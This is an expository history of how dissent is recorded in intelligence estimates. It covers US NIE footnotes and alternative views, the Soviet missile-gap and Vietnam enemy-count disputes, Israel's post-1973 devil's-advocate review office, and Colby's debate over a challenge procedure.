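# Dissent in intelligence estimates: footnotes, minority reports and competing teams

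## How national estimates are written and how dissent is recorded

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment about something a government needs to know but cannot observe directly, such as how many missiles a rival will have in five years or whether one country means to invade another. Several agencies usually have evidence and opinions on the question. When they disagree, the drafters can print the minority's view beside the majority's, or they can redraft until everyone will sign, as Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee broadly does. A government can also seek disagreement by appointing someone to argue the opposite case or by giving the same files to a second team. The United States has tried all of these methods since 1950, and most of the well-documented cases are American.

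The central document in those cases is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the most authoritative joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. According to Ford (1993), in *Estimative Intelligence*, the features that make a paper an NIE include pooling all the agencies' evidence and setting out dissenting views. Ford, a former acting chairman of the council that now produces the estimates, dates the system to the autumn of 1950. American intelligence had just failed to give clear warning of both North Korea's invasion of the South in June and the Chinese offensive a few months later.

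### From request to finished paper

*The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) gives a detailed insider's account of the procedure. Sherman Kent, a historian, ran the Office of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1952 to the end of 1967, so he describes its disputes from the chairman's point of view.

An estimate began with a request. In the Eisenhower years, this most often came from the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. A committee of the heads of the intelligence agencies decided whether to take it on. Kent's office then wrote the terms of reference, a short paper that set the subject, the period and the questions to answer, whether or not anyone had the facts to answer them. Each agency sent in a contribution on its part of the subject. The office's staff used these to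 write a draft, which a board of senior officials with no administrative duties criticised in detail before it left the building.

Representatives of the other agencies then went through the CIA's draft with a board member, paragraph by paragraph, a stage that officials call coordination. Kent recalled that the best representatives brought sheets showing the sentence they objected to crossed out beside its replacement, while the worst said a paragraph made them uncomfortable but could not explain why. Any disagreements they failed to settle went to their chiefs, who met under the chairmanship of the Director of Central Intelligence and either concurred or dissented. The paper then went out in the director's name. An ordinary estimate took six to eight weeks, and a major one on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, however, one official drafted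 a paper in about half an hour and the agency heads cleared it the same night.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), the National Intelligence Council, which answers to the Director of National Intelligence, is responsible for producing National Intelligence Estimates. One or more analysts prepare a draft, senior officials from the agencies coordinate it, and the agency heads and the director consider the result. It then goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two intelligence committees of Congress.

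Kent thought that coordination improved far more estimates than it damaged, chiefly because far-fetched claims were dropped once people from other agencies examined the evidence for them. But John McLaughlin, who oversaw the process as the CIA's deputy director half a century later, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation watered judgments down, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both can be right, because a process that removes bad arguments may also weaken a good one that only a single agency holds, unless that agency has another way to get its view to the reader.

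### The director's paper and the agencies' footnotes

General Walter Bedell Smith became Director of Central Intelligence in October 1950 and set the rules for estimates on the 20th, at his first full meeting with the agency heads. The estimate would be the director's own. The agency heads could argue with him, but even a clear majority could not outvote him. He could not make them agree, and any who still disagreed could record their view in a footnote. A directive of February 1946 had already required joint reports to note any substantial dissent.

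Kent called dissent "the indispensable corollary" of the director's primacy. He reasoned that agencies made to bargain their way to a single text on a controversial subject would have produced platitudes, and that if the director had forced his text on them, they would have rebelled and joint estimating would have collapsed. He partly blamed the weakness of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff's papers during the Second World War on the Chiefs' insistence on full agreement, though he admitted that he had no first-hand knowledge of the papers.

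Oddly, this meant that the director could not dissent from his own paper. Early in 1956 Allen Dulles, Smith's successor, disagreed with all the agency heads about how Arab states would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. He could have imposed his view and left the others to a footnote, but he gave the majority one paragraph of the main text and took the next for himself. In September 1962 an estimate concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place strategic offensive weapons in Cuba. The director, John McCone, correctly believed the opposite, but the paper did not mention his view.

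Dissenters could write almost anything, at almost any length. One director said they could even write the Lord's Prayer. In April 1962 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, dissented from an entire estimate on Laos in nearly 1,000 words. His reason had little to do with evidence. He had heard President Kennedy say something at the White House that he thought made the paper irrelevant and perhaps offensive to the president. But by custom, the chairmen strongly discouraged footnotes that questioned colleagues' sanity or morals, or reminded readers that the dissenter had been right before. From November 1965 each dissent also bore a personal name, because Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had tartly asked who the "nameless dissenter" behind an office title was.

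The discouragement of "I told you so" mattered because nobody else tracked for long whether estimates had proved correct. In 1955 the agency heads ordered studies of how past estimates had turned out, and Kent's office tried for almost three years, on more than a hundred papers. The method worked for things that could be counted or dated, such as economic growth or a weapon's entry into service. On less tangible questions, the office often had only a newer estimate to compare with the old one. The studies lapsed in 1958. Presidents reading an Air Force footnote had little evidence of how often Air Force footnotes had proved correct.

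An agency that cannot accept a judgment "takes" a footnote, usually after long argument, and others may then "join" it, usually in a low voice. Footnotes are much rarer than disagreements among analysts, according to Robert Carlin, who headed the Northeast Asia division of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) from 1989 to 2002. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, he writes that analysts readily threaten a footnote but their superiors are reluctant to oppose the whole community, so an agency may stay silent and hope that INR will object on its behalf. Drafters can also thwart a dissenter by changing the text late in the process so that the footnote looks pointless and has to come out at the final meeting, even though the dispute is unresolved.

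Carlin is hardly neutral, since he says INR probably takes proportionally more footnotes than any other intelligence office in the world. But Kent, who was on the other side of the argument, also remembered that a footnote was the last thing a representative wanted. An estimate without footnotes is therefore weak evidence that the agencies agreed.

### What each agency has at stake

The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Staff sat at Smith's table, along with representatives of the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, joined in 1958, followed by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which was created in 1961 to serve the Pentagon as a whole. The three service intelligence chiefs gave up formal membership in 1964 but kept the right to dissent. Kent was glad they did, because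 a chief who could record his dissent in a footnote had less excuse for taking it privately to the White House. The group has since expanded to include the intelligence offices of the Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, among others.

An Air Force general once interrupted a briefing on Soviet forces to tell President Eisenhower directly that he disagreed with the estimate. Eisenhower asked why the estimate had no footnote recording the disagreement, then had Dulles withdraw the paper and put it through coordination again. No other agency adopted the general's view, and it ended up in a footnote.

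Several of these agencies belong to organisations that buy weapons or fight wars, and the enemy's strength affects their budgets. In the late 1950s the Air Force, which wanted a large fleet of B-52s, dissented from the judgment that the Soviet Union would enlarge its heavy bomber force only modestly. Army intelligence objected to any suggestion that a large conventional war would soon turn nuclear, since a nuclear war would leave the Army with little to do. During the Vietnam War the Navy, whose ships were blockading the coast, dissented whenever a draft suggested that supplies were reaching the South in small boats. Civilians had interests too. INR had instructions to consult the State Department's policy desks on draft estimates, and its representatives sometimes defended whatever policy the department was promoting.

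Kent conceded that he was perhaps unfair to attribute footnotes to budget interests. Officers who had spent their careers equating the Army's strength with the nation's safety did not see their dissents as lobbying, and Kent's own board had a stake in the drafts it was defending. An agency with an interest in the outcome may also know the most about the equipment in question. A reader who suspects a motive therefore still has to weigh the agency's reasons, but a short footnote may not give any. Carlin complains that many footnotes are reduced to a bare denial for lack of space.

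### One disagreement in three wordings

In the 1970s drafters began to move the larger disputes, especially those about Soviet strategic forces, from footnotes into the body of the estimate, where each side could give its reasons. Dulles had improvised the same arrangement in 1956. Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), traces many of the measures that followed the 2004 intelligence reform law to the 1970s, when there were many experiments in analysis. The National Security Act now provides for "alternate views" in estimates whenever the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, considers such views appropriate.

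An invented case shows what the change does for a reader. Suppose that most agencies believe a fictional country, Ruritania, has resumed making nerve agent at a chemical plant, while INR believes that the plant makes pesticide. In the older form the main text stands unqualified and the objection sits at the bottom of the page:

> Ruritania has resumed production of nerve agent.
>
> Footnote: The Director of INR believes that there is insufficient evidence for this judgment.

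An alternative view puts both positions in the main text, with their grounds:

> Most agencies judge that Ruritania has resumed producing nerve agent, because the plant has imported the necessary chemicals and soldiers guard it. INR judges that the plant probably makes pesticide, which requires the same chemicals, and notes that photographs show none of the air filters that workers handling nerve agent would need.

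Consensus drafting, in which the agencies rewrite until nobody objects, might yield this:

> Ruritania may have resumed activities that could support production of nerve agent.

Every agency, including INR, can sign the last sentence because it holds even if the plant makes only pesticide. A minister who reads it cannot tell that the agencies are split into two camps, or that the dispute is partly about air filters. The alternative view includes both facts, and it gives whoever directs the satellites a reason to photograph the roof again.

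### Probability and confidence

Agencies also disagree about how sure to be, which involves two scales that are easy to confuse. Probability is how likely something is. Confidence, usually rated low, moderate or high, is how well the evidence supports the judgment. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about the two candidates in a village election might also give them even chances, but with low confidence, because one conversation with a villager could change the estimate.

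In March 1951 Kent found that members of his board meant different odds by the same phrase. The estimate NIE 29 had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and when he polled the board, one member put the odds at 80 to 20 in favour, another at 20 to 80, and the rest in between. Kent and a colleague, Maxwell Foster, drew up a table that matched words to rough percentages: "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%. They reserved "possible" for things that could happen but whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought the exercise hopeless, and he never got strict rules.

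His table left out the quality of the evidence, which later estimates rate separately. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

A dissent can dispute the confidence of a judgment, its probability, or both. In its short footnote on Ruritania, INR disputes only the confidence, because it objects that the evidence is thin without saying what the plant makes. In the longer version, INR also disputes the probability, judging that the plant probably makes something else. An official deciding whether to bomb the plant would want to know which of these INR meant.

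### Five ways of hearing the other side

Footnotes and alternative views depend on an agency that already disagrees with the estimate. Governments have devised other procedures for when no agency disagrees, or when they distrust the agencies. These procedures differ in who argues the case, what evidence those people can see and whether they believe what they argue.

| Device | Who speaks | Access to evidence | Do they believe it? |
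|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote or alternative view | An agency that took part in the estimate | The shared evidence, plus its own files | Normally yes, as the agency's official position |
| Devil's advocate | A person or office assigned to oppose the prevailing judgment | Usually the same files as the analysts under challenge | Not necessarily |
| Red cell | A small standing unit that writes to provoke thought | Usually its agency's files | Not necessarily, and its papers are not the official judgment |
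| Rival team | A second group that draws its own conclusions | The same evidence as the first group, by design | Normally yes |
| Outside commission | People from outside the agencies, with an official mandate | Whatever the mandate and the agencies' cooperation allow | Normally yes |

Whether dissenters believe their own argument affects what a reader can infer from it. An agency loses goodwill by dissenting in a footnote, so the footnote is some evidence of what informed people think, apart from the argument it makes. An assigned advocate would have argued the case whatever the evidence, and an official who knows this can dismiss the argument. Members of rival teams and commissions usually believe what they write, but a patron who wants a particular answer can choose people who already hold it.

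Kent recalled that representatives sometimes fought for the opinion of an office in their own department even though they had little sympathy for it themselves. When the board member in charge had heard enough, he would offer the representative the right to register a dissent in a footnote, and sometimes a mock decoration called the Tiger Medal for putting up a good fight.

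## Agency footnotes on Soviet missiles and the Vietnam troop count, 1957 to 1967

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. For almost four years, American intelligence tracked further launches from the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, but could not positively identify a launch site anywhere else. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. According to *Breaking the ONE*, Pulcini's history of the estimating system, a 1957 government panel called the Gaither committee greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear capabilities. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

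The agencies forecast how many launchers the Soviet Union would have in each of the next few years, and the dissenters usually gave their own numbers. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for 1961 and the second is for mid-1963.

| Estimate | Main text | Air Force | Army and Navy | State Department (INR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200; 350–450 | 185; 640 | about 140; no separate figure | high end of 140–200; no separate figure |
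| August 1960 | 150; 400 | 200; 700 | 50; 200 | between the main text and the Air Force |
| June 1961 | 50–100; 150–300 | at least 120; 550 | "a few"; 100–200 | 75–125; 200–450 |
| September 1961 | 10–25; 75–125 | about 50; about 250 | no dissent on the totals | no dissent on the totals |

### Counting missiles that nobody had found

In February 1960 the agencies nearly agreed on the size of the Soviet missile force in mid-1961. Their figures in the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* all fall between 140 and 200, and every member of the board thought a larger force unlikely. The agencies based their estimates partly on how many missiles Soviet planners would need to cripple the bases of Strategic Air Command, which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers. Unlike the other agencies, the Air Force believed that those planners sought "decisive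 military superiority" and would not settle for a strong deterrent, so it projected continued growth, to 880 launchers in mid-1964.

Six months later the agencies had re-examined all their evidence and still had not identified an operational launch site. They drew up three illustrative Soviet programmes, A, B and C, to cover the range of opinion. For mid-1961 these implied 150, 200 and 50 launchers respectively, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). According to the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the director, Allen Dulles, thought A the nearest to the truth, the Air Force chose B, and the Army and Navy chose C. INR and the Joint Staff placed themselves between A and B. No other agency named in the text chose A outright, so the central figure was the CIA's own.

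Analysts had looked in many places and found nothing, which the main text treated as a shortage of evidence. The Army argued in its footnote that many of these negative results were evidence against a large force, and that setting them aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

By June 1961 INR and all three services had rejected the range of missile figures in the main text, and the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) contains seventeen paragraphs explaining why. The drafters had relied on their "sense of the tempo" of the Soviet programme and a guess at how much they had missed. The CIA (1961) conceded in an annex that its estimates of Soviet bombers rested on good information about production and units, while the missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence.

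The Air Force attributed the lack of confirmed sites to Soviet secrecy and gaps in American coverage. It believed that six areas already held 10 to 15 launch complexes, and it was studying about 20 more areas. If some of these turned out to be mistakes, it said, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". It is hard to see how any search could have lowered an estimate defended this way.

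The Army and Navy concluded that the Soviet Union had "a few" operational ICBM launchers at most. The missile weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas, depended on railways, and burned liquid fuel that crews could not store in it. Building launchers for it would have been a major undertaking, which the two services thought American intelligence would have noticed. In other Soviet missile programmes, engineers had built a prototype launch site at the test range before the operational sites or at the same time, but signs of a prototype site for the ICBM appeared only in 1960.

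INR objected partly because the estimate gave the probable force but not the largest force the evidence allowed, which INR put at 200 launchers. It argued that without this maximum, policymakers could not tell whether they could safely ignore numbers well above the printed range.

### The satellite photographs of 1961

The next estimate, dated 21 September 1961, cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Censors removed the sources of the new evidence from the State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), but the main one was Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme. In three months analysts had positively identified three ICBM complexes and found a possible fourth, all under construction. At Yur'ya, the most advanced, they counted eight unfinished launchers. They believed they now had good coverage of more than half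 the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

The Army and Navy had been closest, and largely for the right reason. The agencies now concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a small force of the first missile, because it was too cumbersome, and to press on with a smaller successor. At the low end of the new range, the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo from a few launchers, as the two services had said in June. Their forecast of 100 to 200 launchers for mid-1963 was also the closest to the revised one.

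But the search had been less complete than the Army and Navy supposed. Two of the complexes in the photographs, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, were in places that nobody had suspected. If the Soviet Union had built many of the big missiles at such places, it might have been badly wrong to infer from an empty search that there were few. The Army and Navy had also accepted a figure of 140 in February 1960, and did not show better judgment until the following summer.

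The Air Force cut its own estimate by more than half, to about 50, and dissented again. It pointed out that the first missile had been ready for more than 18 months and that test firings continued. It also thought that Moscow's aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial force. The agencies had relied on much better evidence for medium-range missiles, which were aimed mostly at Europe, and the new information supported their existing figure of 250 to 300 launchers.

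### Budget interests and what a reader could learn

The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missile numbers served its budget interests, as its bomber dissents had. According to Gresham, a popular military historian, the head of Strategic Air Command was pressing for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built. The State Department's *September 1961* lists recommendations on long-range nuclear forces for 1963 to 1967 that the Air Force's General Curtis LeMay made on 18 September 1961, three days before the reduced estimate. The timing shows how closely force planning and the estimates overlapped, but it is not evidence of motive.

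The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet force weakened the Air Force's case. The February 1960 figures for Soviet heavy bombers in mid-1964 follow the same order: 200 from the Air Force, 120 in the main text and 75 from the Army. This consistency across two weapons suggests that each service habitually leaned high or low.

The budget explanation fits the other agencies less well. INR had no missiles to buy, yet its estimate was higher than the CIA's. The Navy was sending its first Polaris missile submarines to sea, and a large Soviet ICBM force would have helped to justify them, because submarines could survive an attack that destroyed bases on land. The two services with the most accurate estimates had an interest in the answer, as did the least accurate one.

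In February 1960 the agencies' estimates for the following year fell within a narrow range, which would have falsely reassured a reader. Even the lowest figure, 140, was more than five times the top of the September 1961 range. By August 1960 the Army and Navy had dissented and the highest figure for mid-1961 was four times the lowest, but the midpoint was still much too high. The reasons given in the footnotes were more useful than the numbers. They showed that the agencies disagreed about whether a search that found nothing counted as evidence and about what Soviet leaders ultimately wanted, and better photographs could settle only the first question.

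### Who counted as the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967 the CIA and the American military command in Saigon, MACV, disagreed by a comparable margin about the enemy in South Vietnam, but they agreed on a single text. MACV kept the order of battle, the official list of enemy units and their strength. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst, began working on Vietnam in August 1965. Adams (1984) recalled in *Oral History Transcript* that the list then covered North Vietnamese troops, Viet Cong soldiers, and irregulars, meaning guerrillas and village militia.

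During 1966 Adams worked through documents that American troops had captured and concluded that MACV should at least double its figure for irregulars. MACV had put them at 100,000 in early 1962, and by his account nobody in American intelligence had studied the question since. An unpublished MACV study put the number at 198,000, and one captured document gave a figure of 330,000.

MACV was fighting a war of attrition and wanted to show that it was approaching the "crossover point", at which the enemy lost more men than he could replace, according to Charlie Company's *Order of Battle*, an unofficial history. A much larger enemy count was therefore awkward, and the same history puts the CIA's count as high as 430,000. The two organisations argued at conferences in Honolulu in February 1967, at CIA headquarters in August and in Saigon in September. According to Blood's *Intelligence Drama*,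 they had seemed near agreement at first, but the dispute hardened after MACV's intelligence branch changed leaders.

McNamara, the defence secretary, knew of the dispute and asked the CIA for regular counts made without the military. Richard Helms, the CIA director, thought this could be very disruptive. He commissioned a special estimate, SNIE 14.3-67, and told the two sides to agree, according to War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong*. In Saigon, the military would not accept a total above 298,000. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* quotes a cable whose writer accused MACV of stonewalling under orders. The writer inferred that General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, had in effect forbidden any total above 300,000.

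### How the total came down

Helms accepted the lower total, and the drafters reduced some of the numbers and left whole groups out of the sum. Adams recorded the changes in a CIA memorandum of 9 November 1967, *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text*. The first draft put the enemy's administrative troops, such as supply and medical staff, at 75,000–100,000. Successive drafts lowered this to 50,000–75,000, then 40,000–60,000, then "at least" 35,000–40,000. For a while the drafts included a caveat that the number could be considerably higher, but the drafters deleted it.

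The agencies issued the estimate four days later, and one archive catalogues it as the CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). The table combines figures from the last draft Adams saw with figures from the issued estimate.

| Group | Estimate, November 1967 | Military command | Higher figures at the CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | about 118,000 | no separate figure | Adams thought this too low |
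| Administrative troops | at least 35,000–40,000 | one specialist thought 100,000 possible | 75,000–100,000 in the first draft |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | 65,000, later 70,000–90,000 | Adams: upper limit of at least 120,000 |
| Self-defence militia, open and secret | no current figure | about 120,000 in a September draft | Adams: print the command's figure |
| Political organisation | hard core of 75,000–85,000, outside the total | 75,000–85,000 | Adams: at least 100,000 |
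| Total | at least 223,000–248,000 | no more than 298,000 | up to 430,000; Adams: over 500,000 |

The individual figures that Adams favoured add up to roughly 530,000, and the militia and the political organisation account for about three-quarters of the gap between that sum and the printed total. Most of the gap was therefore about whom to count. MACV had a respectable argument that adding the self-defence militia to regular infantry could badly mislead anyone planning a battle. The militia were largely unarmed and partly trained villagers of all ages, many of them women, who served part-time and never left home.

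But in the same passage of the estimate, the agencies conceded that the militia inflicted casualties on allied forces. In August 1967 they had still listed the militia as part of the enemy organisation in the CIA's *Problems of Viet Cong Recruitment and Morale* (1967), and had left the counting to the coming estimate. There they said they could not estimate the militia's present size with any confidence, although MACV had done so in September. They reported that the militia might have numbered 150,000 in early 1966 and had since suffered losses, but not that MACV had a current figure. The new total also covered a different set of people from the old order of battle, so the two were not directly comparable.

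### Adams's protest and Helms's choice

Adams wrote in a memorandum that the draft was "less than candid" and that phrases such as "at least" could hide tens of thousands of soldiers. He described its history as a series of attacks by soldiers and politicians and retreats by intelligence officials. With his superior's permission, he sent the memorandum to the CIA's analysts, the Board of National Estimates and the director's special assistant on Vietnam. He stated that the views were his own. An individual analyst had no right to a footnote, and his protest stayed in the CIA's files.

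As director, Helms could have printed the CIA's figure and let the Defense Intelligence Agency record the military's disagreement in a footnote, which would have put both counts in front of the president. Instead, he briefed Congress with the lower figures in early January 1968, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*. Westmoreland had told reporters the previous November that the enemy was running out of men.

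At the end of January the Viet Cong launched the Tet Offensive, attacking hundreds of targets across South Vietnam. Adams later charged that as many as 10,000 Americans had died in it because "the generals had played politics with the numbers". He could not show that a higher printed total would have saved them. The scale of the attacks discredited the claim that the enemy was short of men, although it could not reveal how many village militiamen there were. Two weeks later the CIA agreed to reopen the count, and in April it held a new conference on the subject.

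### The later verdicts and the case for agreement

Harold Ford, who wrote the CIA's own history of the dispute, concluded that the agency's estimates of enemy strength had been considerably more accurate than anyone else's, and that senior policymakers had overridden its objections to MACV's figures. He also criticized the agency, his former employer. In 1998 the Association of Former Intelligence Officers noted that Reuters had read his study as an account of the CIA slanting its views to suit policymakers. Moïse, a historian who acknowledges a bias toward his own book on the dispute, traces much of the evidence to the 1984–85 trial of Westmoreland's lawsuit against CBS over a documentary about the count.

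In a later account of Adams's career, the CIA defended its handling of him, pointing out that he had briefed the Board of National Estimates in full and had gone to Saigon with the negotiating team. His colleagues and superiors generally believed that the CIA needed considerably more research before it could challenge MACV decisively. That is a fair reason to doubt a count of half a million, but it does less to explain why the drafters left out the militia figure that MACV's own staff had produced.

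The broader defence is that officials would not have used a paper the military disowned. Pulcini finds that the estimates office usually pushed for consensus because it thought an agreed text served policymakers best. In the introduction to Kent's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), the historian Donald Steury writes that an estimate's credibility depended less on its analysis than on the standing of the institution behind it. A public fight with the generals in wartime could have weakened the CIA's standing.

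The Soviet estimates are evidence against this defence. They had included open disagreement among the services since at least 1960, yet in December 1967 McNamara still trusted them enough to cite them to President Johnson against the Joint Chiefs' requests for new weapons. The agreed count of the Viet Cong, by contrast, lasted about three months. When Helms softened a Soviet estimate in 1969 to avoid a clash with the Nixon administration, a White House staff member complained, by Pulcini's account, that the text was "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions".

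## Devil's advocates and red cells, from the 1973 war to the CIA Red Cell

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose intelligence chiefs had thought war unlikely until the last hours. They had ample evidence, since both armies had massed on the borders under cover of exercises. American intelligence also missed the attack. An official review that December found that the evidence, though not conclusive, had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" (quoted in Penney 2012, *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*).

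Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the Agranat Commission blamed the failure largely on an assumption that Israelis came to call "the concept". Under this assumption, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* describes the underlying belief more broadly, as a conviction that Arab states would not start a war they could not win. Anyone who held the concept could explain away each new troop movement, because Egypt still lacked the aircraft. But Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, had decided on a limited war that did not require them.

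The few people who read the signs differently had no way to be heard. Ministers relied almost entirely on assessments from military intelligence, known as Aman. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later wrote in an essay for INSS, a Tel Aviv research institute, that the defence minister's forum excluded agencies with other views, including his own. He also complained that ministers saw critical reports only with an interpretation by Aman's research division, which often stripped them of their meaning. Within the army, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant at Southern Command, wrote two papers in the first days of October arguing that the Egyptian exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on.

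### The Israeli review office

After the war, Israel tried to make sure decision-makers heard more than one opinion. According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), the army's regional commands began producing analysis to compete with Aman's, and the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) acquired research departments. The commission also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser who would coordinate the services and present a single view. The few attempts to create this role were brief, because the services threatened to isolate any such adviser and successive prime ministers did not want a go-between.

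Aman also created a small department to criticise its own work. Israelis call it the review department, or *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite appears to be true". The department mainly reviewed the work of Aman's research division, which Yosef Kuperwasser headed for five years until 2006. He described the reviewers as experienced officers whom the analysts respected and who were known for unconventional thinking. Their memoranda went straight to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers, so no superior could hold one back as Siman-Tov's had done.

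The office regularly writes papers opposing assessments that the analysts have already issued, and it also examines sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Covering so much is difficult for such a small staff. In *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 INSS review of a Hebrew history of the office, Kobi Michael writes that reviewers who cover everything seem superficial to the specialists, but those who stick to a few subjects have nothing to contribute elsewhere. A reviewer who shakes the analysts' confidence may also be shut out of their discussions, and then he misses facts and loses arguments. The history's three authors, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, recommend a middle course between confrontation and conversation.

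They also found that the office's influence was closely tied to how much the intelligence chief trusted its head. The office therefore depends on the goodwill of the man whose organisation it criticises. One chief, Tamir Hayman, turned the office into a civilian body. The Mossad and the Shin Bet tried review offices of their own, with little success.

Individual analysts can also dissent by writing a "different opinion" memorandum disagreeing with their own department, but they seldom do. Kuperwasser suggests this may be because the official assessment already includes their views, and says senior officers do not criticise those who write them. But he was a senior officer himself, and an analyst who expected to need his approval might have described the officers' reaction differently.

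Maarachot's history *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate") argues against judging the office by how often it has been right. If a few reviewers were consistently more accurate than the whole research division, it would make sense to abolish the division and keep the reviewers. Their job is to draw attention to the exception. The argument is sound, since someone who opposes every prevailing judgment will usually be wrong if those judgments are any good, but it leaves the office with little evidence to cite when it wants people to listen. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, a reviewer quoted in the history, recalled that opponents attacked the office's work as conjecture, and that it was much better at analysing than at persuading.

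### Colby's search for a challenge procedure

William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for a month when the 1973 war began. On 27 October he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that American analysis needed "an automatic challenge" to the consensus. According to Marchio, who traced the episode through declassified files, Colby's staff were proposing a challenge mechanism outside the intelligence agencies by December. They noted that everybody wanted one but would argue over the details.

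Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who ran the staff, had one of his people play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974. He then suggested ways to make the role permanent. The officer in charge of an estimate could appoint someone to look for weaknesses in earlier papers on the subject, or an agency that already disagreed could take the role. Graham worried most about estimates that the agencies had passed unanimously year after year. He proposed adding an annex to those estimates with a dissent clearly labelled as artificial.

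The staff then spent most of the year on a feasibility study, which they finished in November 1974. They interviewed current and former managers of analysis, whose cooperation any scheme would need. Part of the case for change was that Colby had abolished an earlier safeguard, Kent's old office and its review board. He replaced them with National Intelligence Officers, senior specialists who each supervised the estimates on a region or topic. Most of the drafting now fell to analysts whose main work was reporting the day's events.

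Most of the managers opposed a permanent advocate. Many thought that analysts should settle their differences early, while drafting, and some papers had deadlines too short for a formal challenge. Others expected that an advocate whom everyone knew to be playing a role would drift toward extreme positions, an idea psychologists have since tested in the laboratory. One former head of CIA analysis cited George Ball, the State Department official who had argued against the Vietnam War inside the Johnson administration, as proof that using a devil's advocate might be done once but would not work in general. Johnson's circle had treated Ball as its designated doubter and continued the war.

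A National Intelligence Officer raised the harder objection that a policymaker can do little except worry about an advocate's contrary view if nobody has grounds to think it correct. Even sceptics allowed one exception: they thought a worst-case analysis was worth having when the less likely outcome would do serious harm to the United States.

Richard Shryock, who led the staff's reviews of past failures, thought a challenger should serve analysts rather than the customer, as this debate assumed. He wanted the challenger to help analysts notice what they had overlooked, because his reviews kept finding the same weaknesses: preconceptions, self-reinforcing consensus, and absorption in the latest reports. He preferred someone who did not read all the current intelligence, since an outsider was useful for seeing the problem differently.

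George Carver, who headed the National Intelligence Officers, replied in a memorandum he called "Devilish Advocacy". He granted that majorities were sometimes wrong, but thought it rash to build a system on the premise that they always were. He also thought the proposal showed a "disquieting lack of confidence" in the analysts' professionalism, and argued that his officers could ensure a proper debate without a new system. Carver had an institutional interest in that answer. He had also seen what could happen to unwelcome opinions, because in 1967, as special assistant on Vietnam, he received Samuel Adams's protest about the enemy count.

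In February 1975 Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, offered Colby a compromise. The National Intelligence Officers would make sure that each paper represented minority views, and their chief could appoint a devil's advocate for any interagency paper that was unusually significant for American interests and policies, made clearly controversial judgments, or would probably have very important and harmful effects on American attitudes and policies if its estimates were wrong. The advocate would be a senior, experienced officer who stayed with the paper throughout and collected other people's dissents as well as making his own. Where an error could do very serious damage, he and the responsible officer would report in writing to the director or the interagency board.

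The second condition would have brought in an advocate when agencies were already arguing, which is when one was least needed. The October 1973 judgment was dangerous because nobody disputed it. The other two conditions could have covered it, but only if someone had recognised in advance how much depended on a paper that everyone accepted. Wilson's scheme gave that task to Carver, whose own officers had produced the paper.

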